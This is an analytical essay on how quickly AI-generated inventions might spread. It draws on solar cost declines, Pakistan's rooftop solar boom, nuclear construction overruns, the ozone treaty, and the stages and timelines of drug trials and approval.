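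Official projections underestimated how quickly solar would get cheaper. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 scenarios for how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which cut them by about 80% over the decade. The average projected rate would have cut them by less than a quarter.

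The cost of solar electricity fell from $300,000 per megawatt-hour in its first commercial use in 1957 to about $20 roughly six decades later, according to Bistline's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, a review of the book of the same title. The $20 figure fits sunny sites better than average ones. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for new large solar plants at about $43 in 2024, still well below the cost of most new fossil-fuel plants.

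Way and colleagues estimate that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would probably save money even if climate change did no harm. They put the expected saving at $5 trillion to $12 trillion, depending on the discount rate, and the chance of any saving at about 80%. But they forecast the cost of solar power for a given amount built, and don't predict whether governments would allow companies to build that much. They expect that sustaining current growth for another decade will probably require policies that stimulate demand, and that ending fossil fuel use completely will require policies against fossil fuels.

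### Who paid for the learning

Someone has to buy a technology while it is still expensive. Suppose a new product costs 100, the established rival costs 33, and producers have made a million units. At a learning rate of 20%, they must make another 31 million before the two cost the same. Buyers of those 31 million would pay about 45 each on average, or roughly 380 million more in total than the rival would have cost them. No single buyer has much reason to pay that extra, because later buyers can free ride on the manufacturing knowledge it produces, just as people can free ride on others' efforts to clean the air.

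Customers with unusual needs paid for the early improvements in solar technology. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) follows the technology from a satellite in the 1950s through a series of larger markets, each with customers willing to pay less than the last. This worked partly because solar panels are useful at almost any size, with the largest installations a billion times bigger than the smallest.

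Governments paid for much of the rest. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994, and the cost of an installation fell by more than 65% over the next decade, according to MacroPolo (2021). Germany guaranteed solar producers long-term contracts at prices above the retail price of electricity, a policy called a feed-in tariff, and raised the payments substantially in 2000 and 2004. With a large and predictable market, equipment makers could design machines for solar factories instead of adapting ones from the computer industry. Investors funded much larger plants, and China later took over most of the manufacturing.

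The German policy came out of a political conflict. MacroPolo traces it to worries about energy security, a growing environmental movement, and distrust of nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The policy was also expensive, and German customers paid for it. A critical Project Syndicate commentary, written as the government prepared to cut the payments, cites an estimate of more than $130 billion in subsidies. The policy may have been a poor bargain if one counts only the electricity Germany's panels produced, but it looks much better if one includes the cheap panels that the rest of the world now buys.

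Solar power might have become cheap without these subsidies, only later. Way and colleagues note that a rule in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year forecasts about as well as Wright's law. Production grew so steadily that the two rules are hard to tell apart in the data. If costs fell because time passed, the subsidies did little to lower them. The history of the factories and their machines favours the view that demand mattered, since nobody builds a specialised production line without a market for its output. Nemet goes further in *Guest Contribution*, a post about his book, where he asks why solar power took so long to become cheap and argues that committed governments could speed up similar technologies.

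Politics made solar cheap in the first place. Pakistan offers the best evidence that cheap solar can then overcome political resistance.

### Pakistan's solar boom

Pakistan had agreed to reduce energy subsidies as a condition of an International Monetary Fund programme. Electricity prices nearly doubled for many customers within a short period, according to REN21, an international renewable energy network. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan’s Solar Surge* reports that businesses and households that used a lot of electricity were paying up to 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while rooftop solar power cost about 5 cents.

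Buyers responded quickly. Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, twice as much as in 2023, and by August 2025 its total imports had reached about 50 gigawatts. The World Resources Institute (WRI) finds that imports since 2019 exceed the combined capacity of the country's power stations by 2 gigawatts. Only 0.7 gigawatts went into large solar farms connected to the grid.

Panels produce nothing at night, so a gigawatt of solar yields much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of gas. Even so, the energy think tank Ember estimates that Pakistan's solar output rose from 7.7 terawatt-hours in 2022 to 36.6 in 2025, about as much as the country got from hydropower or from gas (Business Recorder's *Rooftop solar adoption saves Pakistan $12bn in LNG imports, says study* (2026)). The true figure is uncertain because many small systems are unmetered.

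Most of these buyers did not need cooperation from grid operators. The Payne Institute counts 5.3 gigawatts of rooftop systems with an official arrangement to send surplus power to the grid, and estimates that 19 gigawatts had no such arrangement and another 8.3 had no grid connection. A factory owner who wanted cheaper power could import the panels, hire an installer and switch them on. This roughly fits Amodei's category of technologies that individuals can choose, as opposed to those that require a collective decision.

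Government policy still helped. Usman Ahmad, who runs a Pakistani solar installation company, told TaiyangNews' *Pakistan* that the boom would have been impossible without tax-free imports, subsidised loans and generous payments for surplus power. He has a commercial interest in such policies, but the tax exemption did make panels cheaper. Raising grid prices was also a political decision, although officials were trying to repair the state's finances, not to promote solar power.

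Cheap solar power spread without Pakistan having to decide whether to adopt it, but the boom started a dispute over who should pay for the rest of the power system. Suppose grid power costs 15 cents per unit, of which 10 cents pay for existing power stations and lines. If solar owners buy less and the grid sells 30% fewer units, each remaining unit has to cover more of those fixed costs, and the price rises to about 19 cents. More customers then buy panels, and the price rises again. Families who rent their homes or can't afford panels end up paying for a grid that richer neighbours use mainly after dark. Pakistan has since replaced net metering, under which a unit sent to the grid cancelled a unit bought from it, with a less generous system.

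### Cheap power in the queue

The owner of a large solar farm in the United States has to sell power through the grid, which means applying to a grid operator and waiting in an interconnection queue. Developers withdrew 78% of the generating capacity they had proposed between 2000 and 2018, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study covered in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* (2025). 14% of proposed solar projects came online, compared with 32% of gas plants. The connection process took 70% longer on average in 2023 than in 2010.

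The queue doesn't account for all of the four fifths of projects that weren't built. Many developers apply for several sites and intend to build only on the best one, and others can't find a customer or a loan. But the wait grew longer throughout these years even as solar power became cheaper. Low costs probably made the queue worse, since cheaper technology makes more sites worth applying for. By the laboratory's count, power plants and batteries with a total capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts were waiting at the end of 2024, considerably more than the combined capacity of all the power plants then operating in the country.

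However quickly AI completes the grid studies, someone still has to pay for new lines. Way and colleagues estimate that in a fast transition, the world would spend $670 billion a year on electricity networks in 2050, compared with $530 billion if fossil fuels stay dominant, and that cheaper energy would more than cover the difference. But a global cost estimate doesn't determine which customers pay for a particular line or whose land it crosses.

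### Why nuclear power stalled

Nuclear plants have produced low-carbon electricity since the 1950s. Yet American companies have started only two large nuclear projects since the 1990s, each to add two reactors to an existing plant. They abandoned the one in South Carolina in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other, Vogtle in Georgia, was supposed to cost $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion.

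The early American record is no better. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, calculate a learning rate of minus 115% for 107 US plants, meaning that the cost of a plant slightly more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that builders had repeated often enough to judge, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

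South Korea's reported costs fell. Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States and more mildly in several other countries, while South Korea's fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three worked, points out that South Korea began by importing large reactors, so it avoided the early experiments. A single utility then designed, built, owned and operated all its plants. In the United States, many utilities ordered plants, and each had to learn how to manage such a project.

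Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, dispute how much this comparison proves. The South Korean figures came from the utility itself and had not been independently audited. Lovering and colleagues also used overnight costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night, and so leave out much of the added cost of delays. For a reactor with an overnight cost of 5 billion, spread evenly over construction and financed at 7% a year, interest adds about 15% if construction takes five years and about 49% if it takes twelve. The total is then about 5.8 billion for the faster plant and 7.5 billion for the slower one.

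The critics have the stronger case on the general trend, since costs rose in nearly every country from the 1970s on. But both sides accept that reactors of similar design can cost very different amounts in different countries, so the physics of fission can't fully explain the costs. China's experience supports this. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, present the country as a lesson in restraining construction costs. According to Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025), they compiled data on individual plants and attribute the cost restraint to standard designs, domestically made parts and a coordinated industrial policy.

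Many supporters of nuclear power blame safety regulation for the rising cost of American plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure how much it contributed. For plants built around one widely used reactor, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Reactor hardware contributed much less. A 1988 government cost database listed several causes: frequent new safety rules, design changes to meet them, work that had to be redone, and poor morale.

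To separate these causes, they studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, another 30% to changes that came out of research and development, and the remaining 40% or so to builders getting worse at the job. In one survey from the earlier period, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools or materials, working in overcrowded areas or held up by other crews. At the two recent American projects, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times slower than the rate in the industry's cost guidelines.

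These shares are rough. The containment building makes up only 3–4% of a plant's cost, and a single design change often served both safety and convenience. Regulation may also have contributed to the bad management, since crews wait when engineers have to redraw a plan. Still, so much of the increase came from the way contractors ran the site that removing regulation might not be enough to make reactors cheap.

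The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules and a long halt in construction. But 40% of the cancellations of American nuclear projects happened before the accident, as Koomey and colleagues note. Political opposition added to the troubles of an industry that was already struggling financially. American nuclear power is therefore not a test of whether a cheap technology can overcome political resistance, because new plants were not cheap.

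Germany's nuclear phase-out comes closer to a real test. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, during a European energy crisis, although their owners had paid for them long before and they therefore cost relatively little to run. The plants needed the state's permission to operate, and a majority in parliament had decided to end nuclear power.

### The ozone layer

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, destroying the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. This was fairly easy because pumps and other propellants were already on sale and cost no more.

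Replacing CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for replacements in the late 1970s and identified some promising chemicals. It cut this research back around 1980, when further regulation had become unlikely. The replacements would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that much more while CFCs were legal.

In 1986 DuPont said it could bring substitutes for CFCs to market in about five years if regulation created demand for them. That September, an American industry group that had fought controls accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. By 1992 governments had agreed to end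 production in industrial countries by 1996.

Historians disagree about whether the substitutes or the political decision came first. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe stress that DuPont could expect to gain commercially from a ban, because CFCs were a cheap product that many firms could make, while DuPont was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements. Some European officials suspected that American companies already had substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argues instead in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately set targets that existing technology couldn't meet, and that the treaty gave companies a reason to invent what was missing. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also dates much of the innovation to after 1987, when panels of engineers kept finding that users could give up CFCs sooner than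 expected.

Both accounts fit the dates if we distinguish expecting a substitute from having one ready to sell. In 1986 DuPont knew enough to expect that it would survive a ban, so it had less reason to resist one. But it had no factories making the replacements, and without a law it had no reason to build them. Some of the later solutions were changes in manufacturing, not chemicals that DuPont could have been hiding. Electronics firms, for instance, found they could clean circuit boards with water or change the soldering so the boards needed no cleaning.

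The ozone treaty, Dotson's best example of political commitment, was also unusually cheap. If a refrigerator sells for $500 and contains $2 worth of coolant, a coolant five times as expensive adds $8 to the price, which few shoppers would notice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports an American government estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have far exceeded its costs, which corresponds to a cost below 1 in the ten-country example of free riding.

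The treaty added rewards and penalties for everyone else. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got extra time, and in 1990 governments created a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. China and India joined soon after. Even this success replaced one problem with another, as Weinberg had said technological fixes tend to do. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those too.

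### When price beat politics

| Case | Did the buyer save money? | Who could still block it? | Who paid while it was expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop solar in Pakistan | Yes, compared with grid power | Hardly anyone, once the panels were in the country | Mostly customers and taxpayers in other countries |
| Large American solar farms | Often | Grid operators, permit offices and neighbours | The same people |
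| New American reactors | Rarely after the 1970s | Regulators, courts and investors | Electricity customers and shareholders, without costs coming down |
| Replacements for CFCs in refrigerators | Not at first | Few people, since the treaty removed the alternative | Buyers of refrigerators |

Low prices did most to overcome resistance where the person who decided to buy also kept the savings and needed no one else's consent. Pakistan's factory owners met both conditions. American solar developers often keep the savings but need other people's consent, and Germany's reactors also depended on others' consent. CFC replacements met neither condition at first, so a law was needed to overcome resistance to them.

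Cost is the condition that AI-made inventions would meet most easily, and they could also need much less early support. In the earlier example, a product that starts at 100 needs buyers to pay about 380 million extra before it matches a rival that costs 33. If AI found a design that started at 50, with the same learning rate, the extra would fall to about 17 million, because the product would need fewer than two doublings of cumulative production instead of five. A single company or a small country could afford that, so the technology would not need a commitment as large as the German parliament's $130 billion.

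This assumes that a better design can replace factory experience. Way and colleagues say that cumulative production rises along with the things that make costs fall, such as research and general effort, but does not itself cause the fall. If research caused much of it, AI could do more of that research before the first factory opens. If most savings came from watching machines break and fixing them, AI could not help with those savings until the machines were running, although it might learn more from each breakdown.

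How an invention is made also affects how quickly it spreads. Koomey and colleagues contrast solar panels and wind turbines, which factories make in large numbers, with nuclear reactors, which crews build mostly on site. A panel maker can correct a mistake in next week's panels, while a reactor builder may wait ten years for another chance and then face a different site and crew. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that automated construction and better site management could cut the cost of a reactor's containment building by 34%, and that stronger materials could cut it by 37%. Even after either of these large reductions, the building would still be more expensive than in 1976. An AI whose inventions were meant to spread quickly would therefore do better to design a battery or a heat pump than a giant carbon-capture plant, even if the plant had a lower estimated cost.

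Existing firms might resist less if they could sell the replacement. DuPont could use much of its old expertise to make new refrigerants, whereas a coal mine owner has nothing to sell to someone who wants solar power. AI could search for substitutes that companies under threat could make in their existing plants. For example, a cement company would probably put up less of a fight against a new binder if it could make the binder in its own kilns.

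Carbon removal doesn't save its buyer money, so it can't follow Pakistan's example. It would have to follow the CFC route, in which the prospect of an affordable technology makes a law acceptable and the law then creates the market. Unlike carbon removal, a medicine has buyers who want it for themselves, and factories can often make it cheaply by the million, but no company may sell it until a regulator has approved it.

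## Where the years go between a medical discovery and its benefit

Amodei guesses that within five to ten years, powerful AI could bring the progress in biology and medicine that human researchers would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. The results he lists include ways to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says he has no rigorous method for this list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

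Cowen thinks that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, approval rather than discovery would determine how quickly new drugs reach patients. Each of them could be right about the stage he focuses on, so resolving the disagreement requires knowing how many years each stage takes.

### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei imagines an AI that does a biologist's whole job, not one that only analyses data. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

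He notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Small projects that few people thought promising have often succeeded, so lack of money can't have been the main obstacle.

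The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Around 2005, researchers got their main clue to what CRISPR does by matching pieces of its DNA to viruses. They couldn't have done this until other scientists had sequenced enough viruses, so even a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked the data.

Amodei limits his estimate to about a tenfold speedup because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. For a new drug, he assumes that each attempt takes about a year from start to finish and that it takes "a few tries" before one works. Several such attempts fit in a decade, whereas at today's average speed a single attempt takes longer than that.

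### From a target to a pharmacy

Drug developers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says that reaching a candidate ready for formal safety tests conventionally takes 2.5 to 4 years. Developers then test the drug in animals, followed by three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in more patients. Developers then send the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

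| Stage | People in the trial | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100 | 2.3 years | About 70% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | About 33% |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 | 3.3 years | About 58% |
| Regulatory review | None | 1.3 years | Most |

The times are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The trial sizes and the success rates for the first two phases are FDA figures reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The phase III success rate comes from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 reply to Amodei. The FDA's guide gives that rate as only 25–30%.

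At the rates in the table, 70 of every 100 drugs that enter phase I reach phase II, 23 reach phase III and 13 pass it. Regulators reject some of those 13, which fits Teslo's overall success rate of about 10%. In November 2026, the FDA rejected the lung cancer drug ivonescimab because its trial had not shown that patients lived longer, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

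The regulator's review takes only 1.3 of the 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval. The share is smaller for cancer drugs. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* gives medians of about 75 months for clinical development and six months for review. Cowen's claim is therefore wrong if "approval" means only the regulator's review, but much stronger if it includes the trials that regulators require, because these take most of the time.

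### Biology, recruitment and paperwork

Some of a trial's length is biological, since a drug needs time to act and side effects need time to appear. The rest is spent signing contracts with hospitals, getting ethics approval, finding patients, shipping the drug and checking the data. Published averages of trial length do not separate biological time from the rest.

A trial that Insilico Medicine began in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much of a trial is spent treating patients. It will treat each patient for 52 weeks, which is less than a third of the trial if it takes the average 3.3 years. The company's earlier phase IIa trial treated patients for 12 weeks, about 6% of the length of the average phase II. A drug may go through several phase II trials, and companies sometimes pause between them to raise money, so the phase II comparison exaggerates the time lost within any one trial.

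Take a drug that needs three years of discovery and then the average 10.5 years of trials and review. If biology accounts for two years of the trials, recruitment and administration take the other 7.2. Amdahl's law then gives these totals:

| What AI or reform changes | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 years | 1 |
| Discovery becomes 10 times faster | 10.8 years | 1.25 times |
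| Review becomes 10 times faster | 12.3 years | 1.1 times |
| Recruitment and administration become twice as fast | 9.9 years | 1.4 times |
| Everything except biology becomes 10 times faster | 3.2 years | 4.3 times |

The two years of biology are an assumption, and some diseases would need far more. Still, halving the time spent on recruitment and administration would save more than making discovery ten times faster. If trials kept their present length, a drug that AI discovered on the first day of Amodei's five to ten years would typically reach pharmacies after that period had ended.

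AI could also increase the number of approved drugs without shortening any trial. With a 10% success rate, companies run about ten programmes in phase I, seven in phase II and two or three in phase III for each drug that regulators approve. If AI chose candidates so well that every one worked, companies would need only one programme in each phase per approval. The same hospitals and patients could then support trials of several times as many useful drugs, although the first would still take years to arrive.

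Such accuracy would depend on trials. Teslo points out that developers train most AI systems for drug discovery on data from cells and animals, which only partly predict what happens in people. Small early trials produce the missing human data, so slow trials also slow the AI's learning. Amodei hopes that AI will design better cell and animal models to reduce the number of attempts in people, but researchers would also have to check those models against human results.

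### Why strong drugs need smaller trials

Amodei blames much of the length of trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need a large study to tell whether it does more good than harm. A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients in each of two equal groups:

patients per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

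Here p₁ is the share of patients who have a bad outcome without the drug, and p₂ is the share who have one with it. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. If hospitals recruit 50 patients a month and follow each for a year, the formula gives:

| Bad outcomes without the drug | Bad outcomes with the drug | Patients needed | Length of trial |
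|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | About 4,600 | 8.7 years |
| 40% | 20% | About 160 | 1.3 years |
| 2% | 1% | About 4,600 | 8.7 years |

Amodei is right about the first two rows. A trial of a drug that halves a common risk needs far fewer patients than a trial of one that cuts it by a tenth, so most of the recruitment time disappears. His argument doesn't hold for the last row, where the drug also halves the risk, but bad outcomes are so rare even without treatment that the trial needs thousands of patients.

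Osteoporosis drugs are slow and expensive to test. Teslo explains that they succeed in phase III 84% of the time, because a rat model predicts their effects unusually well. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Trials of drugs against ageing could be longer still, which makes a 150-year human lifespan one of the hardest items on Amodei's list to test within a decade.

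Teslo also accuses Amodei of confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Amodei had told Patel in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Her distinction is useful, since confidence in a drug does not make a hospital sign a contract sooner. But she treats a trial's length as largely independent of the drug, while the formula shows that a drug with a much larger effect can have a shorter trial.

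Small trials also miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 80 people has a 92% chance of producing no cases. Researchers would have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A regulator could approve a very effective drug on less evidence and watch for harm afterwards, but it would be accepting a risk on behalf of the first patients.

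Another way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner. A surrogate endpoint is an early sign, such as bone density, used to predict the outcome patients care about, such as fractures. AI could help find such signs. However, Teslo says it took 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, mainly because the data were scattered across companies, few funders would pay for work that benefited all of them, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a trial later showed that they increased deaths.

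The length of trials affects which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites research which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts early signs that a treatment works for blood cancers, but does so only about half the time for solid tumours. Each year saved in bringing a treatment to market raised investment by an estimated 7–23%. AI could therefore shift medicine towards diseases whose trials give quick results, unless trials for other diseases also became shorter.

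### What COVID-19 sped up

Moderna took 65 days to go from the coronavirus's genetic sequence to the first injection of a volunteer, according to Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days*. It took another 270 days to get emergency authorisation in the United States, mostly because of trials. Even if an AI had instantly designed the vaccine and tested it in the laboratory, people would have got it only about two months sooner.

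Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked, and companies overlapped trial phases that they normally run one after another. The virus also spread quickly, so researchers did not have to wait long for enough cases. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill by the main analysis. Fewer than 200 cases were enough to show an effect that large, but researchers still needed thousands of volunteers because most people did not catch the virus during the trial.

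Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved these vaccines after about two months. That would have required accepting much less evidence or letting researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Some people would have made that choice during a pandemic, but it is a choice about risk rather than a scientific discovery.

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, cut much of the administration that clinical trials usually involve. Its organisers at the University of Oxford enrolled their first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. Doctors filled in a short online form, a computer assigned the treatment at random, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. Much of the follow-up data came from existing health records, so hospital staff had little extra work.

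By June the organisers had compared about 2,100 patients who received dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with about 4,300 who received usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the first group and 25.7% of the second had died. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of patients, but the organisers had enrolled them all in less than three months. Weak effects slow trials mainly when patients are hard to recruit.

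RECOVERY had advantages that most trials lack. Thousands of people had the same illness at the same time, their outcomes were clear within a month, and one national health service treated nearly all of them. Researchers can't recreate those conditions for a rare disease. But RECOVERY's simplifications required no new science, so hospitals and regulators could use many of them now in trials for common conditions such as heart attacks and strokes.

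### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Rentosertib is the best-documented drug to come from AI. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills people within a few years of diagnosis. One AI system selected the protein TNIK as the target, and another generated the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from choosing the target to naming a candidate took about 18 months, at least a year less than usual.

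The phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and with only about 18 patients per group, a few unusual ones could have changed the averages considerably. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an independent review, treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

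The phase III trial should help settle this. It will enrol 320 patients, each of whom will take the drug or a placebo for a year, so it could not finish before July 2027 even if every patient had joined on the first day.

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along. The FDA is giving it a priority review and plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027. About 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. This is the kind of large, quick effect Amodei has in mind, but Takeda still collected data on nearly 3,000 people. Whether AI discovered the drug is open to dispute. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The site also reports that the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug as of October 2026.

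The wider record of AI-discovered drugs is short. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that they tend to do better than other drugs in phase I but might lose this advantage later. Phase I results are weak evidence of whether a drug works, and most candidates fail in phase II. Verge Genomics, for instance, used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial. Investors are more confident, and Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company, raised $5 billion in November 2026 without having begun a human trial.

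So far, AI has most clearly saved time in discovery, which took only three of the 13.5 years in the example above. Insilico Medicine says it now takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, which would cut one to three years from the total. Today's systems are much less capable than the AI in Amodei's forecast, so their results don't show how well his virtual biologist would choose drugs.

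### Countries compete for trials

China, Australia and the United States have made it easier to start trials, or are trying to. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* reports that companies can give volunteers the first dose within five to six weeks and can claim a 43.5% tax rebate on research. China now offers to review eligible trial applications in 30 working days, half the previous limit. Chinese sites can also enroll patients two to three times faster than American ones.

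Approving clinical trials faster may only modestly shorten the total time from discovery to benefit. According to *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*, new drugs that reached the Chinese market in 2023 took an average of 7.2 years from their first trial approval there, compared with 7.6 years for those that reached it in 2022. These drugs entered trials under older rules, so the newest ones could reach the market sooner.

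In June 2026, American officials responded to the loss of early trials to both countries by announcing Operation TrialBlazer, which aims to cut six to twelve months from early development (Fierce Biotech, *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*). The FDA formally launched its main pilot programme in September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). It lets companies submit laboratory data, manufacturing details and the trial plan separately and get comments on each, while research institutions advise them on their drafts.

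Six to twelve months is 4–7% of the 13.5 years in the earlier example, and even that saving may be optimistic. Harpreet Singh, a former director of cancer drugs at the FDA, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most early delays arise at the hospitals and clinics running the trials, not at the agency.

The FDA has also changed the later stages. In February it stopped routinely requiring two large trials and began to accept one with supporting evidence. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so the change probably does more to reduce cost and the number of patients needed than to save time. A voucher scheme, begun in 2025, promised to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities. By June 2026 seven drugs had been approved under it, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts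 ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*. But patient and industry groups asked for a pause, citing secretive selection and interference by senior officials, and by November the scheme was reportedly winding down.

These reforms partly support the idea that companies can get around a strict regulator by going elsewhere. The companies' departure put pressure on the United States to loosen its own rules, and a House committee has asked the FDA to study an Australian-style scheme (BioSpace's *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*). An AI that produced many more promising drugs would add to this pressure. It would also give countries a reason to weaken protections for volunteers, which are part of why trials are slow.

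### A cheap treatment that many children don't get

Amodei observes that societies generally use new medicines once they exist. Oral rehydration salts (ORS), a cheap mixture of sugar and salts that a parent can dissolve in water, are a major exception. Doctors showed in the late 1960s that ORS could replace the fluid lost through diarrhoea. Diarrhoea still kills nearly 500,000 children a year. Almost all of them would survive with ORS, but nearly half of diarrhoea cases worldwide are not treated with it.

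Most health providers in developing countries know that oral rehydration salts (ORS) work, yet few prescribe them. *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) tested three explanations with more than 2,000 providers in 253 Indian towns. Providers might run out of ORS, earn more by selling antibiotics, or believe that patients don't want ORS.

Actors visited the providers unannounced and described a two-year-old child with diarrhoea. Some asked for ORS, some asked for antibiotics and some expressed no preference. Some of those with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, to remove the provider's profit motive. The researchers also gave a six-week supply of ORS to all the providers in half the towns.

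| Possible cause | Effect of removing it on ORS prescribing | Estimated share of under-prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that patients don't want ORS | Up 27 points, from 28% to 55% | 42% |
| Empty shelves | Up 7 points on average | 6% |
| Profit from other medicines | No effect on average, up 9 points at pharmacies | 5% |
| Causes the experiment did not identify | Not measured | 47% |

Each share depends on the size of an obstacle's effect and how common the obstacle is. If every patient showed a preference for ORS, prescribing would rise from 42% to 66.5%, according to a figure that Raffio (2024) reproduces. That would close 42% of the gap to 100%.

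The main cause they identified was providers' mistaken belief that only 18% of their patients wanted ORS. In household surveys, it was the treatment people preferred most. But the belief may have had some basis. In 2012, Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley asked 404 Indian caregivers which medicine was strongest against diarrhoea, and 62% put antibiotics first, compared with 23% for ORS (*Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, 2013). A parent can want ORS and still think an antibiotic is stronger, and a provider may notice only the belief about antibiotics.

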